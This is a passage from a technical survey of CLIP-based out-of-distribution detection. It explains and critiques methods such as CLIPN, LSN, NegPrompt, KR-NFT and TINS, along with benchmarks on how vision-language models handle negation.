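| New score only | 11.4% | 33.3% | 43.6% | 12.2% |
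| Background training only | 11.8% | 41.8% | 25.3% | 7.2% |
| Both | 9.9% | 23.3% | 21.9% | 3.6% |

Both parts lower FPR95 in every test. Background training helps more on the traffic pictures, while the new score helps more on VOC against OpenImages. NegAS also lowered FPR95 on all four tests with Grounding DINO, an object detector with a different design. On VOC against OpenImages, however, SyncOOD did better, reaching 13.3% with a conventional detector by using a generative model to paint invented outliers into pictures.

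The 23.3% in that test also depends heavily on the settings. With ten negative labels instead of 20, FPR95 was 40.6%, and with 30 it was 38.2%. Training adds random noise to the negative labels' vectors, and FPR95 was 33.4% without noise, 36.0% with a standard deviation of 0.01, 23.3% with the default of 0.05 and 41.9% with 0.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of noise to coverage, since the negative labels lie farther from the OpenImages classes than from the MS-COCO classes, but that would not explain why a little noise does worse than none. Twenty words mined from a dictionary in NegLabel's manner gave 42.4%, which is 19 points worse than generated labels at the default setting, but with 30 labels the gap is less than three points.

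## Teaching CLIP to match "no" prompts (CLIPN)

CLIPN pairs each ID class name with a "no" text, such as "a photo without a dog", instead of adding negative labels for outliers to match. If an image matches this text better than "a photo of a dog", it probably shows no dog. If the same is true for every ID class, the image is probably an outlier. CLIP can't make this comparison reliably, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, trained a second text encoder for the "no" texts. On the usual ImageNet-1k test, their better decision rule had an average AUROC of 93.10% and an FPR95 of 31.10%.

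### How CLIP handles "no"

Wang and colleagues used CLIP to compare the dog photographs in CIFAR-10 with four texts: one for dogs, one for cats and a "no" version of each. The photographs should be close to "dog" and "no cat", and far from "cat" and "no dog". With the original CLIP, the similarities for all four texts overlapped. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better*, found the same fault in image search, where "this is not a photo of a {class}" returned photographs of that class.

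*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) later measured this problem with NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples. In one task, the model must choose the correct description of an image from four options, so chance is 25%. On photographs from the VOC2007 dataset, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct option named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it said something was absent ("This image does not include a cat").

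A score of 3% is far worse than guessing. The wrong options for a dog photograph include "This image does not include a dog", and CLIP tends to match the photograph to that one because it contains the word "dog". Larger models did no better, even with seven times as many parameters in the image encoder.

*Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) lists newer results on the same questions. Singh and colleagues trained CoN-CLIP on negated captions, and the last row shows CLIP after further training on the data that Alhamoud and colleagues generated.

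| Model | COCO, affirmative | COCO, negated | VOC2007, affirmative | VOC2007, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.1% | 6.8% | 82.6% | 3.3% |
| CoN-CLIP | 15.6% | 32.9% | 24.8% | 23.2% |
| CLIP trained on NegBench's data | 73.1% | 33.2% | 85.0% | 31.7% |

Training on negated captions helps with negated answers, but the results are still close to chance. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) uses a simpler test, which measures how often an image without X scores higher than an image with X for the query "no X". Chance is 50%. CLIP scored 11.2%, CoN-CLIP 17.2% and the model in the last row of the table 12.7%, so all three usually gave the higher score to the image with X.

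The training data is one likely cause of CLIP's trouble with negation. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) cites a count that found negation words in only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) adds that a training batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". CLIP can therefore reach a low loss by matching the nouns and ignoring the rest.

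The text encoder does, however, keep some information about the word "no". Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier on the encoder's intermediate vectors to tell the originals from the negated versions. At the fourth layer, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time. This information has little useful effect on how the final vector compares with images, but its presence makes it plausible that retraining the text encoder alone could help.

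### A second text encoder

CLIPN consists of three networks: CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder, and a second text encoder that receives only "no" texts. The second text encoder starts as a copy of the first. Training changes its weights, while the weights of CLIP's two encoders stay fixed.

CLIPN still classifies ID images with CLIP's original text encoder, so its ability to recognise a dog, for example, doesn't change. Singh and colleagues instead retrained CLIP's only text encoder to make CoN-CLIP, and the table above shows that its accuracy on affirmative answers collapsed on both datasets.

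Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of "no" text. The handwritten kind puts an image's caption into a template chosen at random, such as "a photo without {caption}" or "a photo not containing {caption}". The learned kind replaces the negative words with 16 trainable vectors, much as CoOp replaces the words around a class name. Only the training losses shape these vectors, so they need not correspond to "no" or any other word.

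CLIPN was trained for ten epochs on CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images, in batches of 2,048 on four graphics cards. Training uses no ID images or ID class names, so one trained model works for any list of classes. Training CLIPN also takes less computation than training CLIP because the image encoder is not updated. In a small trial on the same machine, one training step took 0.14 seconds for CLIPN and 0.22 seconds for CLIP. After training, each text encoder processes the class names once, and the extra computation per image is negligible.

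### The two losses

Let s_ij be the similarity between image i and caption j in a batch, and let s_ij^no be the similarity between the same image and the "no" version of that caption. CLIPN turns the two into a probability that the "no" version fits better:

$$p^{\text{no}}_{ij}=\frac{e^{s^{\text{no}}_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}+e^{s^{\text{no}}_{ij}/\tau}}$$

This is a softmax over just two texts. Training also adjusts the temperature τ.

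The image-text binary-opposite loss treats the "no" version of an image's own caption as false and the "no" versions of all the other captions in the batch as true. With N images in the batch, it is

$$L_{\text{itbo}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big(1-p^{\text{no}}_{ii}\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\log p^{\text{no}}_{ij}$$

Each image has one caption of its own and 2,047 that belong to other images. The formula averages the two groups separately, so they have equal weight.

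Suppose CLIP gives a dog photograph a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with a caption about a car. If the "no" versions of these captions start with the same similarities, each has a probability of 0.5, and each part of the loss is 0.69. If training then lowers the similarity of the "no" dog caption to 0.25 and raises that of the "no" car caption to 0.15, their probabilities at τ = 0.01 become 0.007 and 0.993, and each part of the loss falls to 0.007.

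The text semantic-opposite loss uses no images. It pushes the vector g_i of each caption away from the vector g_i^no of its "no" version. Wang and colleagues print it as

$$L_{\text{tso}}=\frac1N\Big(2-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert g_i-g^{\text{no}}_i\rVert_2\Big)$$

and state that it falls to 0 when every pair points in opposite directions. All the vectors have length 1, so opposite vectors are 2 apart. With the 2 outside the sum, the loss would then be 2/N − 2, or almost −2 for a batch of 2,048. It reaches 0 only as the average of 2 minus the distance:

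$$L_{\text{tso}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(2-\lVert g_i-g^{\text{no}}_i\rVert_2\Big)$$

The two versions differ by a constant, so the error doesn't affect training. The total loss is the sum of the binary-opposite and semantic-opposite losses.

The two losses conflict when taken to the extreme. If the "no" version of the car caption pointed in exactly the opposite direction to the caption itself, its similarity with the dog photograph would be −0.10, compared with 0.10 for the caption. The probability that the "no" version fits would then be almost 0, but the binary-opposite loss requires a value near 1 because the "no" version is true of the photograph. Training therefore has to stop short of full opposition. A fully opposite vector would also add no information, since its similarity with any image would be the ordinary similarity with a minus sign.

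### Two decision rules

As a detector, CLIPN uses an ordinary text and a "no" text for each ID class. The ordinary texts give the usual softmax probability p_j for each class j. The "no" text for class j gives a separate probability p_j^no that the image does not show that class.

The competing-to-win rule looks only at the most probable class. If that class is j, the score is

$$S_{\text{CTW}}(x)=1-p^{\text{no}}_j$$

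and the detector accepts the image if the score is at least 0.5. In other words, it accepts the image if the best class name fits at least as well as its "no" text.

The agreeing-to-differ rule uses all the classes. It creates an additional, unknown class with the probability

$$p_{\text{unknown}}=1-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(1-p^{\text{no}}_j\big)\,p_j$$

where K is the number of ID classes. The detector rejects the image if this probability is greater than every p_j. For example, suppose that three classes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

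| "No" probabilities | Sum over the ID classes | Unknown class | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.16 | 0.84 | reject, since 0.84 > 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.54 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.58 | 0.42 | accept, since 0.42 < 0.6 |

Wang and colleagues introduced agreeing-to-differ because competing-to-win is too aggressive when several classes are almost equally probable. Suppose three dog breeds have probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and "no" probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. Competing-to-win uses only the first breed's values and rejects the image. Agreeing-to-differ gives the unknown class a probability of 0.275 and accepts the image.

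Agreeing-to-differ can also be too strict, because it compares the unknown class with only the most probable ID class. If five breeds have a probability of 0.2 each and every "no" probability is 0.25, the unknown class gets 0.25 and the detector rejects the image, even though each breed's ordinary text matches the image better than its "no" text. This could happen often in ImageNet-1k, which has many similar classes.

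Wang and colleagues call both rules threshold-free because a user doesn't need ID images to set a threshold. AUROC and FPR95 don't test this feature, since neither uses the rules' built-in cut-offs. The closest test of those cut-offs used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. Agreeing-to-differ accepted 45 outliers, while the maximum softmax probability accepted 666, 410 and 171 at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. But Wang and colleagues don't report how many ID images each detector rejected, and a detector can accept fewer outliers simply by rejecting more images of both kinds.

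### Results on the usual test

The table gives the ImageNet-1k results for the B/16 size of CLIP.

| Outlier set | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, competing-to-win | FPR95, agreeing-to-differ | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, competing-to-win | AUROC, agreeing-to-differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.91% | 28.58% | 23.94% | 94.61% | 90.88% | 95.27% |
| SUN | 37.59% | 31.64% | 26.17% | 92.57% | 89.38% | 93.93% |
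| Places | 44.69% | 37.55% | 33.45% | 89.77% | 86.85% | 92.28% |
| Textures | 57.77% | 56.59% | 40.83% | 86.11% | 78.28% | 90.93% |
| Average | 42.74% | 38.59% | 31.10% | 90.76% | 86.35% | 93.10% |

Agreeing-to-differ beats MCM on every outlier set by both measures. Competing-to-win has a better FPR95 than MCM but a worse AUROC, so it must accept more outliers than MCM at some stricter thresholds. The outliers it accepts often get high scores, which suggests that some "no" texts produce wrong predictions with high confidence.

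CLIPN's results also vary between training runs. The research group xmed-lab, which released CLIPN's code, lists three runs of a version that adds an averaged "no" prompt. With agreeing-to-differ, the average FPR95 was 32.8%, 26.0% and 29.6%. On Textures alone, it ranged from 34.73% to 45.12%. MCM and NegLabel don't have this variation because they involve no training. EOE's average of 30.09% falls within CLIPN's range, so the two are hard to rank on this test. NegLabel's 25.40% is slightly better than CLIPN's best run.

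Results on small images were more mixed. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and three outlier sets, agreeing-to-differ had the best average FPR95, at 47.75%. ODIN, an older method, averaged 57.48% but did better than agreeing-to-differ on two of the three sets. Wang and colleagues also split each CIFAR dataset into ID and outlier classes. In that test, CLIPN's AUROC was 90.08% on CIFAR-10, below ZOC's 93%, and 82.51% on CIFAR-100, about the same as ZOC's 82.1%.

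### Which parts of CLIPN matter

Wang and colleagues also trained CLIPN without the semantic-opposite loss and with handwritten "no" texts. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet-1k.

| Rule | Losses | "No" texts | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing-to-differ | binary-opposite only | learned | 93.08% | 91.61% | 89.83% | 89.52% | 91.01% |
| Agreeing-to-differ | both | handwritten | 92.75% | 91.55% | 89.65% | 92.15% | 91.53% |
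| Agreeing-to-differ | both | learned | 95.27% | 93.93% | 92.28% | 90.93% | 93.10% |
| Competing-to-win | both | handwritten | 84.05% | 82.53% | 79.99% | 77.62% | 81.05% |
| Competing-to-win | both | learned | 90.88% | 89.38% | 86.85% | 78.28% | 86.35% |

Without the semantic-opposite loss, CLIPN's AUROC is barely higher than MCM's 90.76%. This is surprising because the loss uses no images and has no direct connection with outliers. The loss may help by moving the copied encoder further from the original, which gives a caption and its "no" version nearly the same vector.

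Learned "no" texts help the competing-to-win rule most, raising its average AUROC by more than five points. This makes sense because that rule depends on a single "no" text, while agreeing-to-differ can spread the effect of a bad "no" text over several classes.

The exception is Textures, where learned texts improved competing-to-win by only 0.66 points and made agreeing-to-differ 1.22 points worse. The drop may be chance, since the AUROC for Textures varied by almost three points across the three released runs. On the other three sets, agreeing-to-differ gained 2.4 to 2.6 points, slightly more than the variation between runs on those sets.

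### The copied baseline

The difference of 11.64 points in FPR95 between CLIPN and MCM could come partly from their different CLIP weights. Wang and colleagues copied MCM's results from the MCM paper, in which Ming and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP. CLIPN starts from CLIP models with the same design but with weights trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs.

Another score in the two papers suggests how much the weights can matter. Wang and colleagues ran a baseline called MaxLogit, the highest similarity divided by the temperature. It ranks images in the same order as the highest similarity itself, which Ming and colleagues tested as MCM without the softmax. Both groups used the B/16 size and the same outlier sets. Average FPR95 was 69.08% in Ming and colleagues' test and 52.49% in Wang and colleagues'. On Textures alone, it was 86.61% and 48.72%. Some of the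 difference may come from the wording of the prompts, but for this score, average FPR95 differed more between the two setups than it did between CLIPN and MCM.

MCM might not benefit in the same way. On the split CIFAR datasets, the maximum softmax probability had a lower AUROC with the weights Wang and colleagues used than with those from the ZOC paper, by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. Finding out would require running MCM and CLIPN on the same weights.

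CLIPN has a large lead over the simple scores that Wang and colleagues ran themselves. Its FPR95 is 31.10%, compared with 52.49% for MaxLogit, and with the smaller B/32 image encoder the figures are 40.07% and 63.32%. The training clearly helps, and only the size of the improvement over MCM is in doubt. In the ICCV abstract, Wang and colleagues claim gains over the best competitor of 1.1 points of AUROC and 7.37 of FPR95, but the other version of the paper gives 2.34 and 11.64. When *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* reran CLIPN and MCM on common outliers, CLIPN's AUROC was 93.76% and MCM's was 90.52%, which supports a real gain if both used the same weights.

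### Has CLIPN learned negation?

Wang and colleagues say that CLIPN gives CLIP a "no" logic. Their direct evidence is the dog and cat comparison, where they report that CLIPN separates similarities that CLIP mixes together. The comparison covers one pair of classes, and they show it only as a plot. In describing the plot, they also write that dog photographs have a low similarity with "no cat", which is the opposite of the intended result and probably a misprint for "no dog".

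CLIPN could satisfy the binary-opposite loss without understanding "no", so its good detection results don't prove that it understands the word. An easier way would be for every "no" text to have the same similarity, say 0.20, with every image. If a dog photograph had a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with a caption about a car, then at τ = 0.01 the "no" probability would be 0.00005 for the dog caption and 0.99995 for the car caption. These are almost exactly the 0 and 1 that the loss rewards, but the "no" texts would only be setting a threshold on the ordinary similarity. Alhamoud and colleagues found something like this in CoN-CLIP, which was trained on negated captions and maps them to nearly the same point, whichever object they mention.

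The results rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which all "no" texts act as one fixed threshold. Competing-to-win would then rank images exactly as MaxLogit does, given the same class prompts, and would have the same AUROC and FPR95, but its FPR95 is about 14 points lower and its AUROC about 2.5 points lower. The "no" texts could still act as a separate threshold for each class. For example, CLIP might give most images of food a fairly high similarity with "plate", so requiring a higher similarity for that class could improve detection. Such thresholds would be useful without any understanding of negation. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by replacing each "no" text with a fixed number for its class, estimated from CC3M.

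Perfect logical negation would not help outlier detection much. *Similarity Is Not Logic* handles "no X" correctly by estimating the probability p that an image contains X and then computing 1 − p outside the encoder. This is a sensible way to search for images without dogs, but 1 − p gives a detector no information beyond p. CLIPN's "no" texts can improve detection only if they carry information that the ordinary texts lack, such as how closely an image must match a class name to count as an example of that class.

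Some training labels are also wrong, because the binary-opposite loss assumes that a caption is false of every image in the batch except its own. If two photographs in a batch show a man in a suit, training treats "a photo without a man in a suit", made from one photograph's caption, as true of the other. Even if only 1% of the other captions fit a given image, that image gets about 20 wrong labels in a batch of 2,048. Sammani and colleagues document a related problem in COCO, where several images often satisfy the same negated caption but the dataset counts only one as correct. CC3M may have less overlap, since COCO's pictures are often alike.

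Long captions cause a different problem. "A photo without a dog catching a frisbee on a beach" is true for a picture of a dog asleep on a sofa, so labeling the two as a match is correct. But training on that label teaches the encoder to match a "no" text that mentions a dog with a picture of a dog. At test time the "no" texts contain only class names, and "a photo without a dog" is false for the same picture.

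CLIPN's training is better designed than that of some later models in that it covers both denying something that is in the image and denying something that is absent. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) distinguishes between these two kinds of negation and reports that models trained for one do worse than plain CLIP on the other. The two parts of CLIPN's binary-opposite loss cover both, since the "no" version of an image's own caption denies something in the image, and the "no" versions of the other captions mostly deny things that are absent.

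Singh and colleagues nevertheless describe CLIPN as learning yes and no only for simple prompt templates. NegBench's original tests include CoN-CLIP but not CLIPN, so they don't show whether CLIPN has this limitation. CoN-CLIP's results are a reason for caution, though. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists its accuracy as 99.70% on negated captions like those in its training data and 25.70% on NegBench's COCO questions, where chance is 25%. An outlier detector built on CLIPN can avoid this problem by always using the training templates with a plain class name. Searching for "a street with no parked cars" requires a model that handles negation in ordinary sentences, and Wang and colleagues did not test CLIPN on those.

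## Learning negative prompts from a few labelled images (LSN and NegPrompt)

CLIPN needed a second text encoder and millions of captions to represent "no". Two methods from 2024, LSN ("Learn to Say No") and NegPrompt, leave CLIP's weights fixed and use only labelled ID images. Like CoOp, they train only the vectors placed before the class name, but these prompts mean "not this class".

Writing such prompts by hand works poorly because CLIP handles "not" badly, as Nie, Zhang and colleagues also found in the paper that introduced LSN, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts* (2024). A general phrase such as "an unrelated object" is more useful. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* that subtracting an image's similarity to an outlier prompt separates ID images from outliers better than using the ID names alone, but that small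 changes in wording strongly affect the results. This sensitivity is a reason to learn the prompt.

### LSN: a cat is an example of "not a dog"

A classifier that only has to distinguish cats from horses can rely on pointed ears. A tiger has similar ears, so the classifier classifies it as a cat. Nie and colleagues want negative prompts to capture the features that show an image is not a cat.

LSN learns one positive prompt for all classes, using either CoOp or CoCoOp, a later version that adds a vector computed from each image to the prompt. It also learns three negative prompts for each class, each made of 16 vectors followed by the class name. Let s̄_c(x) be the similarity between image x and the negative prompt of class c. After a constant cancels, the loss for an image of class y is

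$$L=-\log\frac{e^{-\bar s_y(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K}e^{-\bar s_c(x)/\tau}}$$

This is the usual classification loss with a minus sign on every similarity. The loss is small when the image matches its own class's negative prompt much less than it matches the other classes' negative prompts.

With three classes (cat, dog and horse) and one negative prompt for each, a cat photograph should match "not dog" and "not horse" but not "not cat". If its similarities with "not dog", "not horse" and "not cat" are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10, the loss at LSN's training temperature of 0.05 is 0.09. If all three similarities are equal, the loss is 1.10.

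At test time, LSN subtracts the smallest negative probability from the largest positive one:

$$S(x)=\max_c\frac{e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}-\min_c\frac{e^{\bar s_c(x)/\bar\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\bar s_j(x)/\bar\tau}}$$

The first term is the MCM score. The table uses LSN's test temperatures, 1 for the positive prompts and 5 for the negative ones, and lists similarities in the order cat, dog, horse.

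| Image | Positive prompts | Negative prompts | MCM score | LSN score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.30, 0.18, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.364 | 0.037 |
| Tiger, as intended | 0.26, 0.16, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.357 | 0.024 |
| Tiger, if "not cat" fails | 0.26, 0.16, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.357 | 0.030 |

In the second row the tiger matches all three negative prompts, and the gap between cat and tiger is about twice as large as with MCM. The tiger would get the same score if it matched all three equally badly, because the softmax depends only on the differences between match scores. The score therefore depends on whether one negative prompt matches much worse than the others.

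Training cannot guarantee this, because it never includes a tiger. "Not cat" could reach a low loss by matching long muzzles, which dogs and horses have and cats lack. A tiger has a short muzzle, so it would match "not cat" as poorly as a cat does (third row). In Nie and colleagues' toy example of LSN, which uses geometric shapes, the outlier contains a shape that training has linked to "not class 1", but real outliers may contain no such feature.

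### Shared prompts and separate prompts

Nie and colleagues argue that each class needs its own negative prompts, because an image can be "not a cat" in many ways and the word "cat" describes none of them. They tested this on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The table compares results when only one kind of prompt, positive or negative, is used.

| Prompt | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
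| Positive, shared by all classes | 14.86% | 97.06% |
| Positive, separate for each class | 16.61% | 96.89% |
| Positive, separate, without the class name | 23.22% | 96.12% |
| Negative, shared by all classes | 81.27% | 82.27% |
| Negative, separate for each class | 21.94% | 95.47% |
| Negative, separate, without the class name | 22.48% | 95.43% |

Sharing the learned vectors across classes helps the positive prompts slightly but makes the negative prompts much worse. When each class has its own negative prompts, removing the class name barely affects them, so almost all their information must be in the learned vectors.

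Learning three prompts for each of 1,000 classes means training about 24.6 million values, compared with 8,192 for a shared CoOp prompt. Nie and colleagues report that negative prompts do poorly with few images, so they used 64 per class on ImageNet-1k and 128 in the smaller tests. Few-shot tests usually stop at 16.

Several negative prompts for one class could also end up identical. To prevent this, LSN penalizes the absolute cosine similarity between each pair of a class's negative prompts, with a weight of 0.1, which pushes them towards being orthogonal. Removing the penalty raised the full method's FPR95 on ImageNet-100 from 8.56% to 10.73%, mostly because FPR95 on Textures rose from 8.26% to 14.47%.

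### NegPrompt: two templates for every class

NegPrompt, introduced by Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, shares its negative prompts among all classes. It first trains a CoOp prompt on 16 images per class and freezes it. It then trains two negative templates, starting from copies of the CoOp prompt. It combines each template with every class name, so 1,000 classes give 2,000 negative texts from only 16,384 trained parameters.

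The training loss has three parts:

- **Separation.** CLIP compares an ID image with all the negative texts, and a softmax over those texts alone gives probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to these probabilities. Outlier exposure uses the same formula to spread outliers evenly over the ID classes, whereas NegPrompt spreads ID images evenly over the negative texts.
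- **Distance to the positive prompt.** The second part rewards a high cosine similarity between each negative text and the positive text of the same class, with a weight of 0.1. Without it, the negative texts could drift so far away that neither ID images nor outliers match them.
- **Diversity.** The third part penalises similarity between the two negative texts of a class, with a weight of 0.05.

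The score is MCM's with the negative texts added to the denominator:

$$S(x)=\max_i\frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j(x)/\tau}+\sum_{l=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\bar s_{l,j}(x)/\tau}}$$

Here s̄_{l,j} is the image's similarity to template l filled with class name j. An outlier that matches one of these filled templates better than any positive text gets a low score.

The separation loss has a weaker effect than Li and colleagues say. It need not move the negative texts away from ID images, because a softmax over those texts doesn't change if all their similarities rise together. With one template, suppose the cat photograph has a similarity of 0.21 with each of the three negative texts. The loss is then at its minimum, and the score is 0.9996 at τ = 0.01. If all three similarities were 0.30, the loss would be the same, but the score would be 0.25.

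Starting the negative prompt as a copy of the positive one probably prevents the bad outcome. The copy gives the cat photograph similarities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.15. Evening these out lowers the match with the negative cat text and raises the other two, so the positive cat text has the highest similarity. Whether a tiger stays close to the negative cat text after the same change again depends on how the vectors generalise.

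This also explains why shared templates can work in NegPrompt but not in LSN. LSN's "not cat" prompt has to match images of dogs and horses well, which one template can hardly achieve for every class name. NegPrompt's negative prompt only has to stay near "cat" without matching cat images especially well.

Taken literally, this starting point would keep the templates identical throughout training, because identical templates receive identical gradients and the diversity loss has zero gradient when they coincide. Some randomness must have separated them in practice, because removing the diversity loss raised FPR95 on ImageNet-1k from 23.01% to 26.53%. Removing the distance loss instead raised it to 27.06%.

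Freezing the positive prompt matters much more. When Li and colleagues trained the positive and negative prompts together, using images from a tenth of the classes, FPR95 rose from 25.86% to 90.07% and classification accuracy fell from 72.1% to 62.8%. In the same setting, a single negative template gave an FPR95 of 27.46%.

### Results on ImageNet-1k

The table gives FPR95 with CLIP-B/16, along with the result of the same team's positive prompt alone.

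| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp, Nie and colleagues | 30.74% | 31.18% | 38.75% | 53.84% | 38.63% | 91.61% |
| CoCoOp with LSN | 21.56% | 26.32% | 34.48% | 38.54% | 30.22% | 92.96% |
| CoOp, Li and colleagues | 29.81% | 40.83% | 40.11% | 45.00% | 38.94% | 91.78% |
| NegPrompt | 6.32% | 22.89% | 27.60% | 35.21% | 23.01% | 94.81% |

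Li and colleagues report an average of 51.68% for CoOp, but their four CoOp results average 38.94%. NegPrompt's improvement over CoOp is therefore about 16 points, not the 28 they claim.

LSN performs about as well as CLIPN, which had an FPR95 of 31.10% and an AUROC of 93.10% without any ID images. LSN's benefit shrinks with more classes. Its negative prompts reduced CoCoOp's FPR95 by 42% on ImageNet-100, from 14.86% to 8.56%, but by 22% on ImageNet-1k. The ImageNet-1k experiment also used fewer training images per class, so the number of classes may not be the only cause. LSN takes twice as long as CoOp for both training and inference.

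NegPrompt's 23.01% is harder to compare with other methods' results. Li and colleagues used CLIP weights trained on LAION-2B, as CLIPN did, and copied LoCoOp's result from its original paper. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list NegPrompt at 37.34%, although they say they take such results from the original papers. They may have rerun NegPrompt with OpenAI's weights. In that case, much of its lead over methods tested with OpenAI's weights would come from its LAION-2B weights. It is safer to compare NegPrompt with Li and colleagues' own CoOp result.

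### Does a negative prompt only restate the positive one?

LSN's loss makes this objection precise. If every negative vector were the opposite of the positive vector for its class, each s̄_c would equal −s_c, and the loss would become CoOp's ordinary classification loss. A negative classifier that only flips the sign of the positive one would therefore train well but add no information.

Nie and colleagues removed parts of LSN on ImageNet-100 to see what each contributes.

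| Version | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.56% | 98.05% |
| Without the learned positive prompt | 14.58% | 96.73% |
| Without the negative prompts | 14.86% | 97.06% |
| Three positive prompts, no negative ones | 15.21% | 97.04% |

The negative prompts alone detect outliers less well than the positive prompt alone, but together they do much better than either, so their mistakes must differ. In the last row, adding more ordinary prompts doesn't bring the same benefit. This control is imperfect because the negative prompts also had separate vectors for each class and a different training temperature. A second positive classifier trained in the same way as the negative prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

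Before the second stage of NegPrompt's training, both negative templates are copies of the positive prompt, so the denominator is three times CoOp's. This makes every score a third of CoOp's but leaves the order of the images unchanged. The whole improvement over CoOp must therefore come from training the negative templates. Li and colleagues also plot average similarities, and on all four outlier sets the outliers match their best negative text more closely than their best positive one, whereas with untrained copies the two similarities would be equal.

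A negative text could still work mainly as a threshold on the positive similarity. Li and colleagues' harder tests, which divide ImageNet's classes into ID classes and outliers, suggest that such a threshold is sometimes enough. With 30 breeds of hunting dog as ID classes and other four-legged animals as outliers, CoOp had an FPR95 of 50.76% and NegPrompt 7.60%, but MaxLogit, which requires no training, came close to NegPrompt at 8.69%. With two mixed groups of common classes, NegPrompt did clearly better, at 22.89% against MaxLogit's 34.34%.

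### Transfer to classes without training images

A NegPrompt template works with any class name, so Li and colleagues trained it on images from only the first 100 ImageNet-1k classes and then inserted the other 900 class names into it. LSN cannot do this because it learns separate negative prompts for each class.

With training limited to a tenth of the classes, FPR95 rose only from 23.01% to 25.86%. Under the same restriction, it was 45.28% for CoOp and 37.09% for LoCoOp. The templates also transferred to tools and vehicles, even though the 100 training classes are all animals. Transfer was weaker for the hunting dogs, where a tenth of the classes is three breeds and 48 images, and FPR95 rose from 7.60% to 19.89%.

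However, the training classes and the new classes both came from ImageNet, and their photographs were of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues tuned several methods on ImageNet and then replaced the ID data with other datasets. The table shows FPR95, and its last column averages four sets of fine-grained classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fine-grained sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, no tuning | 14.28% | 54.54% | 68.72% |
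| NegLabel, no tuning | 12.15% | 54.05% | 41.28% |
| NegPrompt | 29.21% | 63.44% | 68.32% |
| KR-NFT | 11.41% | 53.24% | 40.33% |

NegPrompt does worse than untuned CLIP on both CIFAR datasets. Its templates transfer to new class names, but apparently not to a new kind of image.

### Limiting how far tuning can go (KR-NFT)

KR-NFT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, addresses this loss. It starts from NegLabel's 10,000 mined labels and adjusts CLIP's finished text vectors instead of the prompts. Each text vector c becomes

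$$c'=\text{normalise}(\alpha\odot c+\beta)$$

where α multiplies each component, β is added to it, and the result is scaled back to length 1. The ID names have one pair of α and β, and the negative labels have another. A small network adjusts both pairs for each image. Training uses four images per class, with crops that match the class name poorly serving as outliers. A regularisation term penalises any fall in the cosine similarity between c′ and c.

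Tuning without these safeguards raised FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from NegLabel's 12.15% to 26.08%. Making the adjustment depend on the image lowered it to 20.43%, the regularisation lowered it to 11.86%, and separate adjustments for the two kinds of label lowered it to 11.41%. On new classes, the safeguards therefore mainly prevent tuning from doing harm, since the final result is less than a percentage point better than NegLabel without training.

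The regularisation also worsened KR-NFT's FPR95 on the original task, ImageNet-1k, from 19.08% to 22.79%, so a user whose classes will never change might leave it out. Because the adjustment comes after the text encoder, training doesn't have to pass gradients through it. Training took 0.25 hours, compared with 1.60 hours for learning negative prompts on the same graphics card.

### Learning negative texts from suspected outliers (TINS)

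None of these methods sees a real outlier during training. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, learn negative texts from the test images instead. When an image's score falls below a cut-off, TINS treats it as a suspected outlier and trains an invented word z so that "a photo of z" matches the image. With t as the resulting text vector and v as the image vector, the loss is

$$L=1-\cos(t,v)+\lambda\,\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\big(1+\cos(t,\mu_c)\big)$$

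Each μ_c is a prototype, the average image vector of ID class c over a few training images. The first part ties the text to the suspected outlier. The second pushes the text away from the ID classes, because some suspected outliers will be unusual ID images. Other detectors that adapt during testing have the same problem.

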